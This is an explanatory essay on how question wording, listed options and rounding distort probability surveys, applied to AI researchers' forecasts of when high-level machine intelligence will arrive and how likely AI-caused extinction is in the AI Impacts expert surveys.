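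On the weekday question, the many-way wording raised the average answer by almost as much in the replication (10 percentage points) as in the original (11). The effect size, Cohen's *d*, still fell from 0.87 to 0.48, because it divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, and the general public's answers varied more than the students' answers did. For the job offer, the gap between the medians was 17 points in the original and 20 in the replication. The effect more clearly weakened on the Sunday, lacrosse and share-price questions. The original gap of 30 points in the share of answers at the many-way equal split shrank to 15, 9 and 0 points, even though Ding and Feldman counted anything within five points as a match.

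The estimates of λ in the table assume that everyone pictured the options the wording suggested, but many people did not. With the two-way wording of the Sunday question, 34 per cent gave an answer within five points of 1/7, and only 19 per cent within five points of 1/2. Some people evidently think of the seven days however the question is worded, which would make the true pull stronger than estimated. The IBM results may have a similar cause, because 41 per cent of answers were close to 1/30 with either wording. But that band runs from 0 to 8 per cent, so it also includes people who thought a win for IBM unlikely and never counted the companies.

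So no single value of λ can be applied to a forecast. In the earlier example, where the evidence supports 10 per cent, the gap between a list of two options and a list of five would be about 1 percentage point with the lowest λ in the table and 14 with the highest. Respondents may also depend more on the ranges a question's author supplies when they forecast dates, because future dates lack the obvious, countable units that weeks and share indexes have, but none of these questions tested that.

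### Knowledge and confidence

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein repeated their experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen mechanics saw the full list and 16 saw the first short list. Those with the short list gave "all other problems" 21.5 per cent, while the full-list answers implied 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. However, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with about 16 per cent for the students, which suggests a larger difference. There were too few mechanics to be confident in either interpretation. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports the larger difference, because people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened list, though they still failed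 to adjust fully.

Fox and Clemen found the same pattern for partition dependence. In two of their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis also showed the bias. Decision analysts help organisations make choices under uncertainty, partly by asking people for probabilities, so training in probability is evidently not enough to prevent it.

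*Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports experiments that controlled what people knew by showing them a series of coloured shapes, some of which appeared more often than others. Participants then judged the probability of particular features. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal split over the possible values of the feature. People who felt more confident about what they had learned relied less on the equal split, but when the question made it especially obvious, the bias towards it was strong whatever their confidence. The equal split influenced answers even if it became obvious only when the question was asked, after people had watched the shapes.

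None of these studies tested AI researchers. Their knowledge of AI should protect them somewhat from the effect of the listed options, but unlike the mechanics, who see cars that fail to start and find out why, they have no past arrivals of advanced AI to learn from. When asked about dates, they may respond more like the less knowledgeable participants than their expertise suggests.

### Other explanations for the pull

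People may treat the listed options as information. Someone who knows little about AI and sees the options 2030, 2035 and 2040 could reasonably infer that whoever wrote the question finds those dates plausible. If the writer knows more than she does, it is sensible for her to move her answer towards those dates. Such hints could matter a good deal in public surveys, but they do not explain the Sunday question, because neither wording offers a hint about the weather. Fox and Clemen considered three older explanations of the fault-tree results: that named causes come to mind more easily, that people interpret the categories differently, and that people give the answers they think the researcher wants. They concluded that these could not fully account for partition dependence. Researchers could test the role of hints in an AI survey by telling some respondents that a computer had chosen the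 date ranges at random.

Random error can also produce something that looks like a pull. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit. Each time, there is a chance *d* that they misread a case, counting one that fits as one that does not, or the reverse. If the true proportion is *p*, the average estimate is:

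(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

With *d* at 10 per cent, a true probability of 10 per cent produces an average estimate of 18 per cent, and a true probability of 90 per cent produces one of 82 per cent. The errors push estimates towards the middle because, when an event is rare, there are many more non-occurrences that could be wrongly counted as occurrences than occurrences that could be missed.

On its own this is a pull towards 50 per cent, whatever the number of options. It becomes a pull towards 1/*n* if people have to make their answers total 100. With five options and the same error rate, the average estimates add up to 130 per cent. Scaling them down turns the 18 per cent into about 14. With two options the estimates already add up to 100 and the answer stays at 18. In general, scaling the average estimates in this way gives the same result as the λ formula, with:

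λ = *nd* / [1 + (*n* − 2)*d*]

This is about 0.38 for five options and 0.2 for two. A survey whose answers must total 100 could therefore show partition dependence even if nobody thought about an equal split.

Random error explains the wording experiments less easily. Participants did not have to spread 100 per cent over seven days, and the same amount of error should affect both wordings equally. On the weekday question, the many-way wording moved the average from 57 to 67 per cent, away from the middle of the scale. Costello and Watts's model could produce that only if one wording caused more misreading than the other. Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, and the two averages added up to roughly 100 per cent in nine cases out of ten. Support theory, random error and the pull towards an equal split would all produce this result, so it does not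 help distinguish between them.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, linked the pull to people's doubts about their own reasoning. Participants who said they were less sure that their decisions were right gave answers that varied less with the true probabilities and stayed closer to an intermediate value. In the formula, λ is larger for people who trust their own *s* less. This agrees with what See and colleagues found about confidence. It is also compatible with the idea that people start from an equal split, because a person in doubt needs a default and the list provides an obvious one. Some caution of this kind is reasonable when evidence is poor, but the default depends on how someone else divided the possibilities, which is the problem Keynes raised about the principle of indifference.

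On yes-or-no questions the pull is especially hard to identify, because some people write 50 per cent to mean "I don't know".

### Prices in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, traders can read the price as a probability of about 30 per cent. Economists have reason to expect such prices to be free of partition dependence, because if dividing an event into parts makes the parts too expensive, traders who notice can sell them at a profit, which lowers their prices.

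In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) report four studies in which market prices also leaned towards an equal split among the listed options. Some of the evidence comes from controlled experiments and the rest from existing markets, including horse races and contracts on the values of important economic statistics, where each contract covers a range of possible values. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the existing markets included some with well-informed traders at major financial institutions, and the racing data covered nine years.

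The data from existing markets are harder to interpret than the experiments, because nobody assigned the lists at random. In a ten-horse race, for example, a horse with a 2 per cent chance might be overpriced because gamblers lean towards an equal split of 10 per cent each, or because they enjoy long odds. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised explanation such as a taste for long odds could account for any one of their results, but argue that none accounts for all four. Money and competition evidently do not remove the bias in every market. Traders have less opportunity to correct it in a market on when advanced AI will arrive, because someone who sells an overpriced range of dates in the 2040s may have to wait until then to collect.

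## Why survey answers cluster on round numbers and on fifty per cent

When a survey asks for a percentage, people can usually give any whole number from 0 to 100, but most choose one of a few round numbers. Statisticians call this heaping.

Some of the best data come from the Health and Retirement Study, which has asked older Americans about their expectations every two years since 1992. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the answers from 2006. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the analysis to all seven rounds of interviews from 2002 to 2014, each with between 16,000 and 20,400 participants. Their figures for five of the questions, as percentages of all responses, are:

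| Event | 50 | 0 or 100 | Other multiples of 10 | 25 or 75 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 39.0 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Mutual funds gaining value within a year | 24.7 | 9.3 | 37.8 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| A US economic depression within ten years | 23.4 | 14.8 | 39.8 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Moving to a nursing home | 12.0 | 42.6 | 26.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
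| Medical bills of $8,000 or more next year | 7.9 | 26.0 | 41.9 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

Of the 101 whole numbers on the scale, 80 are not multiples of 5. Respondents chose one of those 80 numbers in about 7 per cent of answers about large medical bills, the highest share for any question in the study, and in about 1 per cent of answers about mutual funds.

In 2006, when the survey contained 38 questions of this kind, only 4 per cent of participants used no numbers other than 0, 50 and 100. Another 26 per cent gave only multiples of 10, and a further 51 per cent gave only multiples of 5. Just 16 per cent gave at least one answer that was not a multiple of 5.

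People choose some multiples of 5 more often than others. On the question about living to 75, the answers 25 and 75 together made up 8.2 per cent of responses, while 35, 45, 55 and 65 together made up 1 per cent. About half of people also rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, for example using multiples of 5 near the ends and multiples of 10 in between. Only about 5 per cent did the opposite. Rounding less near the ends is sensible because rounding distorts very small and very large probabilities the most.

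Giustinelli and colleagues also found that people tend to keep their rounding habits. They sorted participants into seven categories, mostly by the least rounded answer each person gave to twelve questions asked in every wave of the survey. Of the 8,348 people they could compare between 2002 and 2014, 39 per cent were in the same category both times and another 39 per cent were in a neighbouring one. They call this stability "remarkable", but much of it would occur by chance, because two of the categories hold over 70 per cent of the participants. If people had been assigned to categories at random each time, with the categories the same size as in the full samples, about 29 per cent would have been in the same category both times and 39 per cent in a neighbouring one.

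### Replacing a rounded answer with a range

Manski and Molinari proposed treating each answer as a range, with a width that depends on how coarsely that person usually rounds. The later version of their method works as follows:

1. Collect a person's answers on one subject, such as personal finances, from every round of interviews. Separate the answers between 25 and 75 from those nearer the ends of the scale.
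2. In each part of the scale, find the finest step that the person has used at least twice. If she has used it only once on that subject, an equally fine or finer answer on another subject can count as the second.
3. Replace each answer with the range of values that would round to it.

In Giustinelli and colleagues' example, someone answers four questions about her finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85 per cent. Her answers near the ends of the scale, 5 and 85, are multiples of 5 but not of 10, so the method assumes that she rounds to the nearest 5 there. Her answers in the middle, 30 and 60, are multiples of 10, so it assumes that she rounds to the nearest 10 there. It therefore treats her 5 as a range from 2.5 to 7.5, her 30 as 25 to 35, her 60 as 55 to 65, and her 85 as 82.5 to 87.5.

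If the same woman answers "10 per cent" to another question about her finances, the method treats her answer as a range from 7.5 to 12.5 per cent. If her neighbour has given only multiples of 10 near the ends of the scale, his "10 per cent" becomes a range from 5 to 15. The top of his range is three times the bottom, which is a large difference for a risk of something serious.

Taking rounded answers at face value can hide differences in belief or exaggerate them. Suppose two people round to the nearest 25. If one thinks an event has a 40 per cent chance and the other thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, both say 50. If they think the chance is 37 and 38 per cent respectively, they say 25 and 50.

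Requiring two answers guards against making the ranges too narrow. A range that is too wide is less informative but still contains the person's belief, whereas one that is too narrow may exclude it. The requirement is practical because participants gave an average of 107 responses each over the seven rounds. AI forecasters seldom publish enough percentages to meet it. Halstead, for instance, gave 60 and 80 per cent for the Automated Coder. That is one answer in the middle of the scale and one near the end, which is too few to establish his usual rounding step in either place.

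The method also assumes that people have a definite belief and round it to the nearest step. It still works if the belief is a range, as long as the assigned range is wide enough to contain it. It fails for someone who usually rounds to the nearest 10 but says 50 because she has no idea. The method assigns her a range of 45 to 55, although she didn't mean that the probability was near the middle.

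### What people mean by "fifty-fifty"

Giustinelli and colleagues list three things an answer of 50 could mean on the mutual fund question. The person may think a gain and a loss equally likely, may think the chance of a gain is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, or may know nothing about it. Someone who starts from the ignorance prior for a yes-or-no question also says 50. People answered 50 on the mutual fund question about five times as often as they gave each of 30, 40, 60 and 70 on average, but this doesn't show which meaning they intended.

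An answer of 50 per cent can mean even odds or no idea, and the two meanings are easier to separate when the event is unlikely. Several surveys that asked people for the probability of events such as dying from breast cancer had found a suspicious number of 50s among the answers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, tested whether the response format was responsible. The excess of 50s appeared when respondents had to come up with a number themselves, but vanished when they were shown a scale of possible answers. A sincere belief that the probability is 50 per cent should not depend on the format, so they concluded that some people had been using "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea. Interviews in which respondents thought aloud supported this, because people commonly used the phrase to express uncertainty rather than a number.

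Removing the cluster of answers at 50 per cent does not give these respondents more knowledge. Someone who would have said "fifty-fifty" still has to mark the scale somewhere, and a mark at 20 per cent may be no better informed than an answer of 50. The displayed scale helps if it makes her think about the size of the risk. If she just picks a number that looks less odd, her uncertainty becomes harder to see.

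Bruine de Bruin and Carman's *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018) found that visual scales produced fewer "fifty-fifty" answers than open-ended questions did. Answers in every format were related to people's actual health behaviour and outcomes, so open-ended answers still contain real information despite their extra 50s. Where the formats differed, the relationship was slightly stronger for visual scales. Respondents with good and poor number skills both gave their highest ratings to a survey with a visual line from 0 to 100 per cent.

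Another approach is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying within the next ten years, and then to say whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. The researchers expected answers of 50 to mean "don't know" more often than other answers, particularly among people with less education or weaker number skills. The follow-up question lets researchers distinguish identical answers that mean different things, but it relies on people being willing to admit that they don't know.

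Vague information can also lead people to answer 50. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or would die. Others read a numerical range, 60 to 90 per cent or 10 to 40 per cent, either alone or next to the word. All of them had seen an official list of probability terms, though some saw it without the numbers. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind, using a slider that ran from 0 to 100. People who read only the words were more prone to answer 50, even though 50 is outside both ranges. The mention of "half" may have encouraged some of these answers, but it was in every version of the report, so it does not explain the difference. The result suggests that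 showing people the full scale isn't enough to prevent answers of 50 when the message is vague.

Many answers of 50 per cent are imprecise. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, used survey questions whose format let him estimate how much people had rounded. On every question, a substantial share of answers were grossly rounded, including most of the 50s and many of the other multiples of 10.

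These loose answers can distort an average. Suppose 100 people judge a rare event. Seventy of them give answers averaging 10 per cent, ten sincerely believe 50 per cent, and twenty say 50 because they have no idea. The average is 22 per cent, but without the twenty uninformative 50s it is 15 per cent. *What can we learn from the fifties?* warns more generally that treating every 50 as an ordinary answer biases group statistics. Dropping every 50 would also be a mistake, since it would remove the ten sincere answers and lower the average to 10 per cent. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, looked instead at redistributing the excess 50s over the rest of the scale. Any such correction depends on an assumption about what the people who said "fifty-fifty" would otherwise have answered.

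### Why people round

Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to make a definite belief easier to communicate, or to convey that their knowledge is only partial. The survey answers look the same in both cases.

Partial knowledge would make fine distinctions pointless. In Costello and Watts' model of random error, someone who recalls *m* cases and misreads each with probability *d* would, over many repeated estimates, give answers with a standard deviation of

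√[*d*(1 − *d*) / *m*]

With 20 cases and a 10 per cent error rate, the random error is about 7 percentage points. Someone whose estimate could easily have been 7 points higher or lower has little reason to say 62 instead of 60. But random error scatters answers, so it cannot create clusters unless people also round their answers, by choice or habit. The error also does not explain why people use finer steps near the ends of the scale, since in the model it is equally large everywhere.

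The retirement survey gives some support to this explanation. People were more likely to answer 50, or not to answer at all, when asked about mutual funds than when asked whether they would receive $2,500 or more from others over the next ten years. Only 2 per cent of responses to the second question were 50, and 0.4 per cent were missing. However, 72 per cent were 0 or 100, presumably because many people were sure that nobody would give them that much. The two questions therefore differ in their likely answers as well as in how much people know about each subject.

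Habits of speech explain some patterns better than partial knowledge does. Someone who is unsure to within a few points has no more reason to say 25 than 35, yet 25 and 75 are far more common answers. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that people think of them as "1 in 4" and "3 in 4". People also round when they are not judging probabilities. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, 89 per cent of the scores people gave their own health ended in 0 and another 9 per cent ended in 5. Visual scales like the one these respondents used reduce the use of "fifty-fifty", but they do not stop people from rounding to the nearest 10.

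Low effort probably contributes too, but the evidence is mixed. *Video in Survey Interviews* treats rounding as a sign of less thoughtful answers. More people gave at least one rounded answer in live video interviews than in a web survey, which they could complete at their own pace. *Does survey mode matter?* compares phone and in-person surveys of Indian farmers, and also uses rounding as a sign of low engagement. There was reason to expect more rounding by phone, but 46 per cent of reported harvests ended in 0 by phone and 43 per cent in person. Both studies asked for quantities, not probabilities.

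In the retirement survey, people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests tended to round less. That could reflect greater effort, clearer beliefs or more practice with numbers. Some people switch to finer steps near the ends of the scale. They are evidently paying attention to where a small difference matters, so laziness is an unlikely explanation for their rounding elsewhere.

Sometimes the answer format forces people to round. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India in which people showed how likely they were to reach a certain age by placing up to ten beans on a plate. The researchers used only ten beans to keep the task easy, knowing that this limited answers to multiples of 10 per cent. A respondent who believed her chance was 4 per cent had to choose between no beans, which meant she was certain to die before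 that age, and one bean, which meant 10 per cent. A cluster of answers at 10 per cent in such a survey therefore doesn't show how precisely people think.

These causes can operate together. A person with a vague belief may choose 25 over 30 because "one in four" is a familiar phrase, and she may never consider 27 because nobody she knows talks that way. The evidence is strongest that the format affects how many people answer 50, because researchers changed the format while asking about the same kinds of event. Nobody can tell from the clusters alone how much each of the other causes contributes.

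### How heaping affects a group's median

Reports of expert surveys usually give the median answer. With an odd number of respondents, the median is one person's answer, so it is nearly always round when nearly everyone gives a round number. With an even number, it can fall halfway between two round answers. A published median of 7.5 per cent may therefore reflect middle answers of 5 and 10 rather than a more precise estimate.

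A median can also jump when hardly anyone changes their mind. Suppose 21 people give the probability of some catastrophe, and one of them later moves from 5 to 10 per cent:

| Answer | People at first | People after one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The median doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rises by about a quarter of a percentage point. If everyone who answered 5 or more rounds to the nearest 5, the group's median belief was between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent at first and between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent afterwards, so it could have moved only from just below 7.5 to just above. Earlier, it could have risen from 3 to 7 per cent without changing the published median.

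Chance can produce the same jump between surveys. If 52 per cent of a large profession would answer 5 per cent or less and the other 48 per cent would answer 10 per cent or more, the median for the whole profession is at most 5 per cent. A random sample of 100 members would still have a median of 10 per cent or more about three times in ten, and a sample of 1,000 about one time in ten. A reader who saw a median of 5 per cent in the first survey and 10 per cent in the second might conclude that the profession had become twice as worried, even though nobody had changed their mind.

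A large cluster of answers at 50 can also keep the median from changing. Among people who answered the question about mutual funds, 29 per cent said 50. If the rest had been split evenly above and below 50, almost 15 per cent of respondents would have had to switch sides before the median changed. An unchanged median of 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that opinion is stable. The share of people giving each answer reveals much more about both problems than the median does.

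### Round answers from experts

None of these studies tested AI researchers. The link between education and less rounded answers suggests that AI researchers might round less than the general public, but they also have less evidence to draw on than a retired person who can consult her savings and medical history.

Experts in other fields also give round figures. In October 2005, researchers asked public-health experts how likely a bird flu virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people. Most put the probability at around 10 per cent, and a minority put it higher, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. A group of technology experts, whom the article treats as an exceptionally capable lay audience, gave higher figures. The article suggests that they had noticed the health experts' alarm and assumed the probability was high. The health experts'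 figure was therefore useful despite being round, because it corrected the impression their alarm had created.

Round answers can also be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 10 per cent for each of 100 unrelated events whose true probabilities range from 5 to 15 per cent and average 10. On average, ten of the events will happen, as her answers imply. Her answers are somewhat less accurate because they don't distinguish the riskier events from the safer ones, but they don't overstate or understate the overall risk.

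A round answer is more doubtful when the same person gives it to questions that should have very different answers. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent both within five years and within fifty may believe that nearly all the danger lies in the first five years. If not, she is probably using "10 per cent" to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about", and it would be a mistake to use her figure in a calculation.

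## Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates and percentages

No AI researchers took part in the experiments on listed options or the studies of rounding. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI helps fill this gap by giving differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

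The survey's main timing question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to this question estimate when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not it is adopted, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table shows the dates by which the researchers' combined forecasts gave each event a 50 per cent chance.

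| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the 2023 results. The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so its figures show what they thought then. The survey also left out many of the people closest to the newest systems. AI Impacts invited people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and the top AI companies now publish less there than they used to, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

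### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one type of timing question for the whole survey. People given fixed-probabilities questions estimate how many years until HLMI is 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. People given fixed-years questions estimate the probability that HLMI will arrive within each of three set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Both types produce three pairs of a date and a probability.

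Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, which gives a probability of arrival by every future date. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, *k* for the shape and *θ* (theta) for the time scale:

probability of arrival within *t* years = [1/Γ(*k*)] ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 per cent. If *k* is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), which gives HLMI the same chance of arriving in any given year, provided it has not arrived earlier.

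The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near a respondent's three answers rather than exactly through them. It also rises towards 100 per cent whatever the respondent believes, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never be feasible.

The curve can also produce a date the respondent never considered. Suppose she gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 10 years, 20 per cent within 20 years and 35 per cent within 40 years. A curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 92 comes within one percentage point of all three answers. It reaches 50 per cent after 64 years, although she gave no estimate for any period longer than 40 years.

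Her date is very sensitive to rounding. If *k* stays at 1 and the curve has to match only her last answer, rounding 35 per cent up to 40 brings the 50 per cent date forward by 10 years, to 54 years. Rounding it down to 30 pushes the date back by 14 years, to 78 years.

Grace and colleagues then average everyone's probabilities for each date. In a hypothetical survey of two people whose curves both have *k* = 1, one person's curve might reach 50 per cent after 10 years and the other's after 100. The average of their curves would reach 50 per cent after 26 years, when the first person's probability is about 83.5 per cent and the second's is about 16.5 per cent. The average of their two dates would be 55 years. The published date for HLMI is the point where the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent, so it need not match the median respondent's own date and may be one that hardly anyone would have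 chosen.

### Asking for a date or a percentage

In 2023, the averaged curve for people who supplied dates reached 50 per cent after 17 years, in 2040. The curve for people who supplied percentages reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047. Percentage questions had also led to later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the effect as very robust in 2016.

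The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. It is also larger than any difference Grace and colleagues report between groups of researchers. The largest was 11 years, with those who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expecting HLMI earlier than everyone else.

Each person was randomly assigned one type of question, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs on average, and the type of question must have caused most or all of the gap. But random assignment cannot show which type produces better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know. Their equal weighting is a compromise, and if one type is much more accurate, it makes the forecast worse than using that type alone.

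A pull towards an equal split does not easily explain why someone who believes HLMI is 17 years away would give an answer of 34. The three periods in the fixed-years question divide the future into four parts: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. An equal split gives each part 25 per cent, so the probability reaches 50 per cent after 20 years. Someone who expected HLMI in about 17 years might move towards 20, but not past it. If she treated each period as a separate yes-or-no question, a pull towards 50 per cent would raise her low answers and lower her high ones, but would barely change the date at which she reaches 50 per cent.

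The difference may come from the fixed-probabilities question instead. Asking when HLMI will be 90 per cent likely implies that it will almost certainly arrive. A researcher who sees a 30 per cent chance that it never will has no good answer, except perhaps a very distant year. The fixed-years question lets her give a low percentage for every year. On the other hand, people who think HLMI is "unlikely" may write 10 or 20 per cent with little thought for whether the period is 10 years or 40, which would make the fixed-years forecasts too late. The survey's design cannot separate these explanations.

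Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. The longer of the two 2023 forecasts was 34 years, still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So researchers in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than those in 2022 did, even if neither group's date is reliable.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

The difference between tasks and occupations is far larger. In 2023, the researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do all occupations by 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for all occupations.

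An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not know what explains it. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and it was 56 years in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio.

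Support theory, which holds that people judge an event more probable when it is broken down into specific cases, offers one possible explanation. Before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers. Thinking of particular jobs that would be hard to automate may have made "not yet" seem more likely. Respondents asked about HLMI did not go through these steps.

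However, the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include physical work but "tasks" to mean mainly mental work. Others may have thought about when employers would use the machines, despite the instruction to ignore this. Random assignment shows that the differences between the questions together changed the answers, but not how much each contributed. AI Impacts could test the unpacking explanation by asking half the respondents about all occupations first and the individual jobs afterwards.

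The 2023 results contain a similar but much smaller oddity. Researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving, within 27 years, long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years later than their date for AI doing every task better than people. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could outperform people without solving problems that people have mostly failed to solve. The dates also came from different sets of respondents, and only about 250 people judged each individual task.

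Distant dates also moved much more between surveys than near ones. From 2022 to 2023, the date for all occupations became 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 tasks became earlier by an average of one year. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. A small change in percentages also moves the 50 per cent date much further when the curve rises slowly, as it does for events expected late this century or in the next.

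### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

AI Impacts also varied the wording of its extinction questions. In 2023 each respondent received one of three versions at random. Everyone also answered a broader question by dividing 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents judged | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
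| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% (14%) | 5% (9.0%) |

A catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than all the kinds put together. But the question about loss of control produced a higher average in both years. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 percentage points, and if the two groups held the same view, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The gap in 2022 was larger but came from only about 300 people, so on its own it could have been due to chance.

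Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups' answers follow the pattern support theory predicts, in which people find more support for a specific, vivid description than for a general one that includes it. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI researchers are subject to an effect psychologists found in other people.

The 100-year limit lowered the average by only 1.8 points compared with the version that had no deadline, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers may believe that nearly all the danger will come within a century. They may also have a general sense that the risk is "about 5 per cent" and pay little attention to the period.

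The broader question provides a rough test of partition dependence. The equal split is 50 per cent for a yes-or-no question and 20 per cent for five outcomes, so the 2023 averages give this value for λ, the strength of the pull:

λ = (16.2 − 9.0) / (50 − 20) = 0.24

This is within the range implied by Ding and Feldman's replication. But the same calculation for 2022 gives only 0.06, and there is no obvious reason why researchers would have become four times as sensitive to the listed options in a year. The comparison is also imperfect because the two questions describe different events and the same people answered both.

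### Round numbers in the answers

The published statistics show signs of heaping. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer to every version of the extinction question was 5 or 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues also report the distance between the quartiles, which are the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up when all the answers are in order. In both years this distance was 19 points for the general version and 29 points for the loss-of-control version, although the number of people answering the general version rose from 149 to 1,321. Quartiles of 1 and 20 per cent would produce a distance of 19 points, and quartiles of 1 and 30 per cent would produce one of 29.

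Other medians were just as steady. In all three surveys up to 2023, the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within 30 years. Grace and colleagues describe these results as "remarkably stable". Heaping on round numbers can keep a median the same even when some researchers change their answers, so these figures are only modest evidence that researchers' views stayed the same.

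For the general version of the extinction question, the median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions in 2024 gave at least 10 per cent. In 2023 the share was between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the version, which implies a combined figure of roughly 44 to 48 per cent. The combined share therefore rose by about three to seven points, which took it past one half. The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so another sample in 2024 could easily have had a combined median below 10 per cent. Researchers had probably become a little more worried, but the doubled median greatly exaggerates the change.

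Rounding is far too small to explain the disagreement among researchers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania gives the quartiles for the 2024 survey as 1 and 25 per cent and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Answers at the ends of the scale may have a different cause. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of certain inputs, such as funding or researchers' effort. Many more people than they expected answered 0 or 100 per cent. An answer of 100 per cent for funding would mean that halving it would have stopped all progress. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. If so, some of these round answers were not rounded estimates.

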